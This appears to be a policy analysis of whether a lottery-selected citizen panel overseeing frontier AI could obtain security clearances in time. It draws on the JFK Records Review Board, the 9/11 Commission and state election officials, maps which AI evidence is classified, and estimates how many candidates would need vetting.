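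No agency finished reviewing its own records within the 300 days that Congress allowed, and some had still not finished when the board closed in September 1998.

The Review Board's members also needed time to learn. In its recommendations, the Board called its slow start necessary for "five private citizens with no prior involvement with the issue". Members of an AI panel might need longer, because the historians on the Board were already used to working with archives.

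An AI oversight panel would probably also meet more resistance when it asked for files. Most of the Kennedy records were about thirty years old, and the law presumed that the public should see them, whereas an AI oversight panel might ask for information about weapons or intelligence programs that are still running.

Under the act, the President could remove members only for reasons such as neglect of duty and had to report the facts to Congress within ten days. A removed member could sue for reinstatement. But the clearance clause had no similar protection. A president who wanted a member gone could perhaps have withdrawn their clearance instead, leaving them in office but unable to read the files. Congress should close that gap if it uses the 1992 act as a model.

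### The 9/11 Commission

Ten years later, Congress created the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States (the 9/11 Commission) in the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2003*. The President appointed the chair, and leaders of the two parties in Congress chose the other nine. None of the ten could be a current federal, state or local government employee, but the law recommended choosing prominent citizens with deep experience in fields such as intelligence, law enforcement and foreign affairs.

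The law required agencies to cooperate in "expeditiously providing" clearances to members and staff, "to the extent possible pursuant to existing procedures and requirements". It set no deadline and no penalty for delay. It also barred anyone without the right clearance from seeing classified information.

Unlike the Kennedy board's members, the commissioners took their seats before they were vetted. The law required all the appointments by December 15, 2002. At the end of February 2003, only three members had clearances, according to the vice chair, former congressman Lee Hamilton, whose remarks the security news site OODA Loop (2003) summarized.

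Slade Gorton, a former senator who had spent two years on the Senate Intelligence Committee, was among those still waiting for clearance in March. Fryer (2003), in *Gorton still hasn't received security clearance*, reported that the commission was at a standstill while the FBI carried out its checks. The law required the commissioners to begin with the findings of an earlier congressional inquiry, but its clearance requirement prevented Gorton from reading the classified part.

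Hamilton called it "kind of astounding" that someone like Gorton could not get a clearance immediately. An FBI spokeswoman told Fryer that a Top Secret clearance typically took about ten months but could come faster for commissioners who had held clearances before. Nine of the ten commissioners were former governors, members of Congress or senior federal officials. The White House was pressing the FBI to hurry.

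The nurse would have none of these advantages, although her life might be easier to investigate. She has worked at two hospitals, while Gorton had been a state attorney general, a senator and a member of a large law firm. Prominent people can also have more conflicts of interest. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state and the commission's first chair, resigned in December 2002 over possible conflicts. Former senator George Mitchell had withdrawn as vice chair two days earlier, citing suggestions that he cut ties with his law firm. A lottery would probably select fewer people with conflicts like these.

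#### Clearances arrived before the documents

The 9/11 Commission's clearance problem was largely over by July 8, 2003, less than seven months after the deadline for appointments. The commission's *First Interim Report* (2003) stated that the administration had expedited clearances for commissioners and staff, and that the staff of more than 60 now had the clearances they needed. This is the most encouraging result for an AI panel, because it shows that the government could clear a fairly large group in months when the White House supported the work. But the law allowed the commission to borrow federal employees, some of whom may already have held clearances, so the total does not show how quickly the government cleared newcomers.

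The commission was now waiting for most of the documents it had requested. It had sent 16 agencies 44 sets of document requests and 26 requests for briefings. The Executive Office of the President, which includes the White House staff, had not refused any request, but the commission could see or use some of its material only under certain conditions. The Defense Department had not answered requests about NORAD, the command responsible for air defense, and the Justice Department's records were overdue. The commission also objected to the administration's general insistence that agency representatives sit in on interviews with serving officials.

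Publicity seems to have helped the 9/11 Commission a little. The Commission publicly named the agencies it praised and those it criticized, without revealing anything secret. It also credited the FBI's director with assigning more agents and staff after he learned of its concerns. An AI panel could similarly publish a list of its unanswered requests.

An AI oversight panel would also need legal powers. The 9/11 Commission could issue subpoenas and ask a court to enforce them, although its first report put more emphasis on cooperation. The commission had less than eleven months left at that point, so an agency could have avoided a request without refusing it, by delaying until the commission closed. A standing panel would be harder to outlast, but agencies could still wait for members with short terms to leave.

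### State election officials

The third group, state officials, was larger, and there are better figures on how long they waited. Russian hackers targeted election systems in 21 states before the 2016 election, mostly by scanning them for weaknesses. In January 2017 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) designated election systems as critical infrastructure. Because states run American elections, state officials needed federal intelligence about the hackers, but few had clearances.

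In August 2017 the Department of Homeland Security began contacting every state's chief election official to start the clearance process, CyberScoop reported. The department offered to sponsor up to three people per state, or about 150 in total. By March 2018 only about 20 of them had clearances, according to Axios' *Nielsen* (2018), which covered Senate testimony by the department's secretary, Kirstjen Nielsen. Jalonick, Cassidy and Day of the Associated Press specified that these were full clearances. Senator Susan Collins complained at the hearing that she heard "no sense of urgency", even though it was already an election year.

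The numbers improved quickly after that. The DHS inspector general's *Progress Made, But Additional Efforts Are Needed to Secure the Election Infrastructure* (2019) found that 87 of 100 eligible state officials had some form of clearance by July 2018.

| Status in July 2018 | Officials | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Full clearance | 43 | 4 months (longest: 9 months) |
| Interim clearance, full clearance pending | 44 | About 2 months |
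| No clearance | 13 | Not given |

The four-month average is similar to recent waits for a Secret clearance, but it is probably too low for the group as a whole because it covers only the 43 people whose cases had finished. The other 57 were still waiting or had not been cleared. The two-month figure may be either the time officials took to get an interim clearance or the time they had spent waiting for a full one.

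If this figure is the time to an interim clearance, it is one of the few official measures of how long newcomers wait, and it is much longer than the 2026 averages for preliminary determinations. Either way, 13% of the group had no access almost a year after DHS started contacting states. The same share of a 20-person panel would be two or three people.

Processing at DHS also delayed the clearances. Its intelligence office had to process each request before another agency could investigate, and it had four employees handling requests for about 5,000 people in state, local and tribal bodies. A panel could therefore lose weeks at its sponsor before anyone began investigating its members. The election officials also had to meet the same standard as federal employees, so DHS could not save time by asking them fewer questions.

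#### Briefings for people without clearances

Federal agencies briefed some state election officials before they had clearances. On February 16, 2018, state officials attended a classified briefing in Washington hosted by ODNI, DHS and the FBI, according to the Maine Secretary of State's *Secretary Dunlap attends classified DHS briefing on security of elections* (2018). Representatives of all 50 states reportedly took part in the briefings. ODNI told CyberScoop that officials without clearances had received a "one-time limited read-in for a specific briefing". DHS later offered one-day read-ins to election officials in every state who had a need to know.

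This is good evidence that the government can show classified information to a large group of outsiders before it has finished vetting them, though it may not have shown them much. According to Route Fifty's *State Officials Want More Election Security Intel From Feds* (2018), the February briefing was at the Secret level, and more than one attendee found the intelligence lacking. Some state and local officials told the DHS OIG that a classified briefing had given them nothing the news media had not already reported.

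The agencies may have held back their best intelligence from people they had not fully vetted, or they may have had little more to share. The officials could not tell which was true. An AI panel that relied on one-day briefings would have the same difficulty, because it could not confirm that a briefing was complete without access to the files behind it.

DHS also had a plan for emergencies. In October 2018 Chris Krebs, the department's top cybersecurity official, said he could ask state officials to act against a threat without showing them the intelligence, and was confident they would (Route Fifty, 2018). That could work for an official who only needs to disconnect a computer or change a password, but not for an oversight panel, because a panel that accepted an agency's word about secret evidence would not be checking the agency.

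The government also briefed private companies. DHS (2018) announced that month that senior officials had given a classified briefing to members of a council representing private election businesses, including suppliers of voting equipment and electronic poll books. AI companies might also receive classified briefings about threats to their systems. The law creating a panel could give its members the right to see any information that agencies had shared with the companies under review.

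#### After the clearances

The program eventually reached most of the people it was meant for. In 2026 the National Association of Secretaries of State (NASS) reported that most chief election officials and essential state staff held Secret clearances, and that many held Top Secret ones. It called the federal government's threat information immensely beneficial.

The DHS inspector general's second review, *DHS Has Secured the Nation's Election Systems* (2020), was less favorable. The auditors interviewed 37 regional employees of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency. Eight said that the information was overly classified, and seven said that people could get it from public sources. Five said that election officials who attended classified briefings could not share what they had learned with the technicians and county clerks who had to fix the weaknesses, because those people had no clearances.

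These were minority opinions among the employees, and the pandemic prevented the auditors from receiving a classified briefing. But an AI panel could easily have the same trouble with staff. If its members had clearances and its technical advisers did not, the members would have to judge the most difficult evidence without technical help. The advisers should therefore enter vetting no later than the members.

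Clearances also did not guarantee that briefings would continue. Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's secretary of state, said his state received 30 federal threat briefings in 2020 and none in 2026, according to NOTUS's *States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled*. He did not say how many of the 30 were classified. In August 2026, 85 days before the midterm elections, CISA held a conference call with state officials. PBS described the call as one of the agency's first broad efforts to reach them before the midterms.

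Simon, a former head of the secretaries' association, points out in OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections lead to midterm worries* (2025) that states could replace some federal help, such as testing of election equipment, but not the government's secret information. An AI panel would depend just as much on the government for such information, so it would need a legal right to regular briefings as well as clearances for its members.

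### How far the precedents apply to a lottery

The people in all three groups had a professional reputation, a political career or a public office, which most adults in a random group would lack. That affects how much an AI panel can learn from these groups.

| | Review Board | 9/11 Commission | Election officials | Lottery panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for selection | Professional standing | National prominence | State office | Chance |
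| Timing of vetting | Before confirmation | After appointment | While in office | For Congress to decide |
| Earlier clearances | Not required | Common | Uncommon | Rare |
| If someone fails vetting | The President nominates another person | The same leader appoints another person | The official keeps the job but not the access | Another draw, or a seat without access |

The lessons about administration should apply to almost any group, however its members are chosen. Neither law set a deadline for clearances, and a request for speed does not guarantee a clearance by a particular date. A sponsor with too few staff can delay everyone. Secure offices, technical staff and access to documents need as much attention as the members' own clearances.

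The timing of vetting matters even more for a panel chosen by lottery. Congress could copy the 1992 act by drawing a large group, vetting all of them and seating only those who passed, so that every member was cleared from the start. But a lottery panel is supposed to resemble the public, whereas the President could replace one historian with another without changing the 1992 board's purpose. If people with debts or relatives abroad failed more often, replacing them with whoever passed would make the panel less representative. Drawing each replacement from people of a similar age, income and background would reduce the problem, but the panel would still lack the particular experiences of those excluded.

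Alternatively, panelists without clearances could keep their seats and vote on everything that did not require secret evidence. The election officials similarly kept their jobs whether or not they had clearances, because voters or state governments had chosen them and DHS could not remove them. A panel divided this way, however, might come to rely on the members who had read the files.

The precedents are a poor guide to how many panelists would fail to get clearance. A president choosing historians for the Review Board could, like an employer, pass over anyone with an obvious problem, so even a perfect pass rate there would reveal little about a random group. The election officials are a somewhat better guide because they already held their jobs when DHS sought clearances for them. But the inspector general did not say whether any of the 13 without clearances had been refused, were still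 waiting or had never completed the form.

Panelists would also have less influence when something went wrong. Hamilton could complain to reporters and expect the White House to respond, but few people would notice if the nurse complained that her file had not moved for three months. A chair with public standing could speak for the members, and a legal duty to publish the number of overdue clearances would make the delays harder to ignore.

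None of these groups was chosen by lot, so they do not show whether the United States has ever cleared people selected that way. Trial jurors, the obvious comparison, can see classified evidence without being cleared, so their experience does not show how a randomly chosen group would fare in vetting.

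## What AI evidence would require a clearance

Much of the evidence an AI oversight panel would want is not classified. Panelists could find some of it online and see more after signing a confidentiality agreement with an AI company. They would need clearances only for classified information and for Restricted Data on nuclear weapons.

### Published research

On November 30, 2026, the AI company Anthropic published research in which one of its models found a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, a type of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the company showed the results to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing them for others to scrutinize. Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for current security systems but reduced long-term confidence in some lattice methods. Other experts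 pointed out that usable quantum computers are still years away.

A panel could read the research, hire a cryptographer to explain it, and question the critics. The nurse would need help with the mathematics, but not a clearance.

### Company secrets

Most of the evidence about an unreleased model belongs to the company developing it, including the model itself and the results of internal safety tests. The government normally can't classify those results, however alarming, because it did not produce or commission them and does not control them.

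The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models, regularly works with company secrets. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models not yet released. Developers often gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards so that evaluators could see what the models could do.

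A panelist could see such a model without a clearance if the developer agreed and the test used no classified material. The nurse could sign a confidentiality agreement on her first day, without listing her debts or her relatives abroad. The developer might still want to run its own checks, because a stolen model without safeguards could be dangerous.

But a company could refuse to show the panel anything, or insist on terms that stopped it from publishing its findings. Congress could require developers to provide the evidence under a standard agreement that protected trade secrets but let the panel publish its conclusions.

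Nuclear weapons may be an exception. The Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data covers all data on the design of nuclear weapons, whether or not the government produced it. If a model with no safeguards described a working bomb, the company's record of the answer might be Restricted Data.

### Classified tests and discoveries

#### Hacking ability

In June, President Trump ordered agencies to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks (Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

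Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, which may include companies that run critical infrastructure. The order does not require them to have clearances. A bank's security staff could therefore use a covered model before the public had it, while a panelist would probably need a clearance to learn exactly why the NSA had designated it.

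#### Biological and chemical weapons

In June 2025, the Commerce Department told CAISI to lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons. CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also support testing in classified environments. CAISI can therefore produce some evidence that panelists could read immediately and some that they would need a clearance to see.

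Much of the science behind biological and chemical weapons is in textbooks and journals. The classified part of a test would more likely be intelligence about what a foreign government or terrorist group had tried, or about gaps in American defenses. A panel could probably learn from unclassified tests whether a model gives better advice than a textbook, but not whether the advice would solve a problem a particular group was stuck on.

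#### Nuclear weapons

Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, to assess whether Claude models could help someone build one. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the two had developed a classifier, a program that tries to distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about subjects such as nuclear power or medicine.

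A tester has to know a nuclear secret already to recognize it in a model's answer. A panel without clearances could check how often the classifier blocked harmless questions from students. It would have much more trouble checking whether the classifier missed dangerous questions, because the correct answers might be Restricted Data.

#### Weaknesses in encryption

On December 2, 2026, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had told the government about "recent discoveries" affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The agencies did not identify the encryption. According to Matishak and Martin, they saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to switch to quantum-resistant encryption faster.

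Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed the next day that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's lattice research. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the British agency had heard about it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

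This is the best recent example of important AI evidence that the public can't check. A panel deciding how companies should handle such discoveries would want to know how serious this one was, and whether the government was right that most people don't need to worry. The companies that reported the discoveries presumably still have their own research notes. Panelists might be able to read the notes without a clearance if the government had classified only its own analysis, but not if it had also classified the discovery.

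### Which clearance each kind would need

The access requirements in this table are inferred from the subject of the information and who holds it. Agencies could set them higher or lower.

| Evidence | Who controls it | What a panelist would probably need |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's lattice research | Nobody, since it is public | Nothing |
| Unreleased models and internal safety tests | The developer | A confidentiality agreement |
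| The test for covered frontier models | NSA | Secret at least, and Top Secret with SCI approval if the test draws on the NSA's own hacking methods |
| Classified tests for biological and chemical risks | The agencies that supply the threat information | Secret, or Top Secret with SCI approval for intelligence on foreign programs |
| Detailed tests for nuclear weapons risks | Energy Department | A Q clearance, or another final clearance that the department accepts |
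| Unpublished discoveries about encryption | NSA, and possibly the companies | Top Secret with SCI approval |

A Secret clearance would therefore give access to only part of the classified evidence. A panelist with an interim clearance would also be least likely to see the nuclear and encryption files.

### Government documents that are withheld but may not be classified

Journalists often call a document secret when the government has simply not published it. The administration finalized its voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that the framework was still unpublished. Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026) reported that Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, had sued federal agencies over the missing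 details.

The government soon gave the advocacy group 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly". Those pages can't have been classified at the time, since the government released them to an advocacy group. A clearance might not help a panelist get the rest, because officials can also withhold unclassified documents. Congress would need to give the panel a legal right to see unpublished government records, in addition to sponsoring its members for clearances.

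### Clearances for people who work on AI

Recent federal policy has focused on clearing more of the AI industry's own people. In June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which tells defense, energy and intelligence officials to partner with AI companies to protect the companies' most advanced technology. The government may help these companies with "personnel vetting", but the memorandum doesn't specify whether that means full clearances.

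The memorandum also directs the government's personnel agency to start setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government to help with national security problems as needed. Some would presumably need clearances, so the reserve could be a useful precedent for clearing part-time outsiders. But the government would choose these experts for their skills, as it did with the historians on the Kennedy board.

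The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), as the committee reported it in May, would create a three-year pilot program in which the NSA would share intelligence about foreign threats with AI companies that work for the military or the intelligence agencies. When choosing companies, the NSA could consider how many cleared employees they have, or whether they are willing to have more employees cleared. The bill defines "cleared industry personnel" as company employees or representatives who have a suitable clearance and a demonstrated need to know.

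A citizen panel could not join the program, because the bill limits participation to those who develop, deploy or operate AI systems or the infrastructure behind them. Companies in the program could not pass the intelligence to the panel without the NSA's express permission, even if every panelist had a clearance. The bill would also exempt from public disclosure the information that companies gave the government through the program. If Congress wanted panelists to see what the companies and the NSA tell each other, a law creating the panel would have to override these restrictions.

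But the bill has two provisions that Congress could copy for a panel. It forbids the NSA from excluding a company because of its employees' political views, and the same protection could cover panelists who criticize the government. It also requires the NSA to have procedures for rewriting intelligence at a lower classification level or removing sensitive details, so that more people can use it.

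The Intelligence Authorization Act also includes a mandate for an "AI Security Playbook" on protecting companies' model weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) and dealing with insider threats. ClearanceJobs compared it to clearance policy. If companies adopted similar rules for anyone who handled their models, panelists might face some background checks even for unclassified evidence.

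### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a federal AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the Director of National Intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, will head it. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, also oversees clearance policy as the Security Executive Agent.

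That could be awkward for a citizen panel reviewing the task force's work, because its members would need clearances under rules that the head of the task force could change. But Clayton would not normally decide individual cases, and could also use the same authority to help the panel, for example by directing agencies to prioritize its members' cases.

The task force will reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Few consumers or clergy have clearances, so these conversations will probably be unclassified. Members of the public could then give the task force their opinions but not check the classified evidence behind its decisions.

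### Proposals for outside oversight

Two American proposals from 2026 would bring outsiders into AI oversight, but both rely on professionals. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* objects that the NSA's director both sets the classified standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations.

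The proposal deals with secret evidence by choosing organizations that already have secure facilities and Defense Department contracts. Government officials with clearances would still make the final decision. Technical experts would be better than a randomly chosen group at finding errors in a hacking test. But these organizations depend on the government for their work, so they might be less willing than ordinary citizens to question what the test is for.

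The other proposal, a bipartisan House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require large AI developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Auditors could do most of this work under confidentiality agreements. A panel with the right to read the audits could learn a great deal about a company without any classified files.

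In 2024 Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen people to discuss AI in the European Union. In Britain, the campaign group Connected by Data ran a People's Panel on AI in 2023, whose members were also randomly chosen and attended public events around the government's AI safety summit. Both groups were temporary and advisory, and they considered broad policy questions that people can discuss without secret evidence. They therefore offer little guidance on what a standing panel should do when an agency refuses to show it a file.

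### What a panel without clearances would miss

People who want panelists to have clearances can argue that the government is most likely to classify evidence of the worst outcomes, such as a model helping someone build a nuclear weapon or break widely used encryption. A panel that saw only company evidence might spend months on ordinary safety tests without hearing about a discovery that worried the NSA.

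Congress could also make classified evidence more important by passing the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The bill would create an Energy Department program to evaluate advanced AI. Its text on congress.wiki includes "standardized and classified testing" and fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that deploy a system without meeting their obligations. If the bill became law, a panel without clearances might be unable to see some of the results relevant to whether a model was safe to deploy. The bill was still a proposal when AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, summarized it (*Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025).

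The opposing argument is that companies still make most release decisions, mainly using their own evidence. Executive Order 14409 states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models, and companies can decline to take part in the government's tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies this as a possible gap in coverage. On this view, a panel would do better to demand the developer's safety test results than to wait for permission to read the NSA's.

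The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. If officials based such an order on classified evidence, panelists without clearances could not judge whether it was justified.

The second argument seems stronger for most of a panel's work. The panel would depend mainly on evidence the company controls to answer questions such as whether a model deceives its users, whether its safeguards work and whether the company rushed its tests. The first argument is stronger for a few subjects, mainly weapons, cyberattacks and encryption, where a mistake could do the most damage. A panel could therefore start on company evidence without clearances, but it should not claim to have checked the most serious risks until some of its members can read the classified files.

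Unclassified summaries could give panelists without clearances some of the evidence they need. To decide whether a company should delay releasing a model, panelists may only need to know that it can help design a weapon, not the design itself. But only someone with a clearance could compare the summary with the original and tell the others whether it left out anything important.

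## Whether a randomly selected panel could be cleared in time

A panel would need cleared members before it could check classified evidence about weapons, cyberattacks or encryption. The argument that it could have them in time rests on four premises:

1. Enough of the people drawn will agree to go through vetting.
2. Enough of them will pass.
3. They will pass before their term begins.
4. Their clearances will cover what they need to see.

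The first two are probably true. The third depends almost entirely on how much notice the panel gets, and starting early would help little with the fourth.

### A model with 24 seats

East Belgium, a small German-speaking region with its own parliament, has had a permanent Citizens' Council since 2019. In *A New Wave of Deliberative Democracy*, Chwalisz (2019) described it as the first body of its kind to be written into law. Its 24 members choose topics for temporary citizens' assemblies and follow up on what the assemblies recommend. According to Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026), members are chosen by lottery from people who have already served on an assembly, so that they have some experience.

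The original decree gave members 18-month terms and replaced a third of them every six months (the newspaper GrenzEcho, 2019), but parliament later tied the terms to the assemblies, according to Pesch, writing for the broadcaster BRF. Mehr Demokratie's *When sortition becomes an institution* explains that after each assembly, the eight longest-serving members leave and eight new ones join. *The Ostbelgien Model* (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the amended decree provides for five assemblies in each parliamentary term, or about one a year. At that pace, eight seats would open each year and a member would serve for about three years.

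The Council deals with subjects such as housing, care and smartphones in schools, so it offers no evidence about vetting. But an AI oversight panel could copy its size and rotation, and the calculations below assume 24 seats.

### Will enough people agree to vetting?

Organizers of citizens' assemblies send out far more invitations than they have seats. For its 2025 assembly, the German city of Aachen contacted 3,500 people to fill 56 seats, and an independent group in Stavanger, Norway, invited 5,000 to fill 33, according to Mehr Demokratie. That is about 63 invitations per seat in Aachen and 152 in Stavanger. These ratios don't show how many people volunteered, because the organizers then drew the members from all the volunteers.

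Those volunteers were not asked to go through a background investigation, yet members of Aachen's first assembly recalled that when the city's letter arrived, they first wondered whether they had done something wrong. A letter that led to questions about arrests, debts and drugs would worry people more. The Performance Accountability Council admits that many qualified candidates have given up on government work to avoid vetting. People who receive an unexpected letter have much less reason to accept vetting than candidates who wanted the job.

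A national lottery could still find enough people to fill a panel by sending more letters. If the organizers needed 49 candidates, invited people at Stavanger's ratio and lost two-thirds of the volunteers after explaining the vetting, they would have to send about 22,000 letters, which is a small mailing in a country the size of the United States. The people who remained might not resemble the public.

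### Will enough of them pass?

Nobody knows what share of a random group would pass. The two available refusal rates, 0.2% and 8.5%, are for people whom an employer had already chosen. But even a much higher rate would leave enough people to fill the panel's 24 seats. If officials refused one in six of a group of 32, about twice the CIA's rate in 2015, about 27 people would remain.

The bigger problem with refusals is delay, because an applicant who contests a statement of reasons can wait more than a year for a decision. The organizers should therefore plan as if nearly everyone who receives a statement will be unavailable, including those who eventually win.

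### How many people to vet

The second and third premises combine into one number, p, the chance that a candidate who agrees to vetting has a clearance by the first day of the term. No agency publishes p for first-time applicants, so the values here are assumptions. If vetting took too long for one candidate in ten and officials refused one in twenty of the rest, p would be about 0.85. A tight deadline could easily lower it to 0.6.

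If each person has a chance p of clearing in time, independent of the others, the chance that all 24 members do is p²⁴. If the organizers also vet reserves, for n people in total, at least 24 must clear in time. The chance of that is the sum of C(n,k) pᵏ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ for k from 24 to n, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n.

| Assumed p | Chance that all 24 clear, with no reserves | People to vet for a 95% chance of filling 24 seats |
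|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 29% | 27 |
| 0.85 | 2% | 32 |
| 0.60 | About 1 in 210,000 | 49 |

A panel without reserves would therefore almost certainly start with empty seats, even if nearly everyone cleared on time. If each person has an 85% chance of clearing on time, vetting eight reserves raises the chance of a full panel from 2% to 96%.

#### When cases are not independent

Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, assume that people drop out of assemblies independently, because members rarely know each other beforehand. That is reasonable for dropouts caused by illness or childcare problems. But clearance applicants all wait in the same queue, so a surge in cases, like the one in spring 2026, can delay all of them at once.

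If the system runs well half the time, with p at 0.95, and is overloaded the other half, with p at 0.75, the average is still 0.85. But vetting 32 people now gives only about an 80% chance of filling the seats, and the organizers would have to vet 36 to get back to 95%. With no reserves, however, the chance of clearing all 24 panel members rises from 2% to about 15%, because a good period raises everyone's chances at once.

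A complete stoppage is worse because the organizers can't make up for it by vetting more people. If there is a 10% chance that a shutdown will mean nobody is cleared by the deadline, the chance of a full panel can't exceed 90%. To raise that limit, the organizers would have to start earlier.

### Will they clear before the term begins?

The two calendars below start on the day of the draw. Each allows 15 days for the forms, the upper end of the estimates agency officials gave GAO, and then adds the published averages. This may count a few days twice, because the Performance Accountability Council measures end-to-end time from when an agency begins collecting information from the applicant.

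#### An emergency panel in 30 days

Congress might want a panel within a month of an AI accident or a dangerous discovery. The clearance times in this calendar are government-wide averages, which are shorter than the averages for contractors.

| Day | Average case |
|---|---|
| 0 | The organizers draw the panel |
| 15 | Members submit their forms |
| 26 | Preliminary determination for a moderate-risk job |
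| **30** | **The panel is due to start** |
| 39 | Preliminary determination for a high-risk job |
| 55 | Secret clearance, if the government met its 40-day target |
| 90 | Top Secret clearance, if the government met its 75-day target |
| 100 | Secret clearance at the latest average |
| 163 | Top Secret clearance at the latest average |

The third premise fails here. Even if the government met a target that it has never come close to in the published figures, the average Secret clearance would arrive 25 days late. Many members could begin unclassified work on time with a preliminary determination, but a member whose form was rejected even once would miss the start, because fixing a rejected form takes 12.5 days on average.

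Early decisions may get faster because the Performance Accountability Council planned to automate preliminary determinations from August 2026, though its summer report described progress as limited until agencies could use the software more widely. Panel members would still need interim clearances to read classified files, and those might not arrive by day 30. Unless the president ordered immediate access or the members already had clearances, a 30-day panel would have to begin with company evidence.

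#### A standing panel drawn a year ahead

This calendar uses contractors' averages, which are the slowest available.

| Day | Average case, except where stated |
|---|---|
| 0 | The organizers draw the next members |
| 15 | Members submit their forms |
| 212 | Secret clearance |
| 258 | Top Secret clearance |
| 301 | Top Secret clearance, if a 43-day shutdown stopped all work |
| **365** | **The term begins** |
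| 378 | Top Secret clearance, with an investigation in the slowest tenth |

An average Top Secret case would finish 107 days before the term began, and could still finish in time after a shutdown as long as the one in fall 2025. The margin would be larger if an agency appointed the members directly. In the seven quarters to March 2026, the government-wide average time for a Top Secret case ranged from 148 to 220 days.

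The estimate of 378 days for the slowest cases suggests that many of those people would miss the start by a few weeks. The estimate is rough because it combines contractors' averages with the slowest tenth of investigations across all DCSA's applicants. People who received a statement of reasons, which can take nearly two years or longer to arrive, would miss the start by much more. So p = 0.85 looks like a sensible assumption for this calendar, which means vetting about 32 people.

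A year might not always be long enough to clear a panel. GAO found that average times for first-time Top Secret clearances increased from fiscal 2022 to 2025. If they kept increasing, the organizers could draw the next group 15 or 18 months ahead. The main drawback would be that more of the people drawn would move, fall ill or lose interest while they waited.

### Will the clearances cover what members must see?

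Top Secret clearances alone would not give panel members access to SCI or nuclear weapons files, and an agency could still find that members had no need to know. The fourth premise therefore depends much more on the panel's legal powers than on how quickly its members could be cleared.

The government could reduce the panel's need for clearances by classifying less. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* points out that export rules have for decades included public thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. It argues that the government could be similarly open about parts of its reviews of frontier AI. Panelists could then check without clearances whether officials had applied a published threshold consistently, though they would still need clearances to check the measurements.

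The need for clearances also depends on the panel's task. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a randomly selected council that would choose a few acceptable "constitutions" for AI models, which developers would have to adopt to win federal contracts. Its members would probably need very little classified evidence to choose these principles for how models should behave. Congress could give most of an oversight panel's members similar work and limit the classified work to a few subjects.

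### Comparing the remedies

The time savings in this table are measured against the average contractor's Top Secret clearance, which takes 243 days, except where stated.

| Remedy | Time saved | Price |
|---|---|---|
| A pool cleared in advance | Nearly the whole wait when the need arises | Vetting and monitoring people who may never serve |
| Staggered terms | None for each person, but only eight seats are at risk each year | Long terms, and no help for the first panel |
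| Secret instead of Top Secret | 46 days, or 63 on government-wide averages | No Top Secret files or intelligence that requires SCI approval |
| Priority by statute | Up to 168 days, if agencies met the 75-day target | Agencies may not keep the promise |
| Interim access | Probably several months | Some files stay closed, and officials can end access without an appeal |
| A cleared subgroup | The panel can start reading when its first few members clear | Everyone else has to trust them |

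#### A pool cleared in advance

Only a pool of people who already have clearances would reliably give an emergency panel classified access within 30 days. According to the Performance Accountability Council, transferring a cleared person between Defense Department organizations takes about two days. Transfers to other agencies may take longer, so the panel's sponsor should also hold the clearances of everyone in the pool.

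The pool would have to be much larger than the panel, because jobs and families would keep some people from serving at short notice. If each member had an even chance of being free, the organizers would need about 60 cleared people to be 95% sure of finding 24 for the panel. If each candidate had an 85% chance of being cleared, they would have to vet about 70 to get 60. Congress would have to declare that clearing the whole pool is a genuine requirement.

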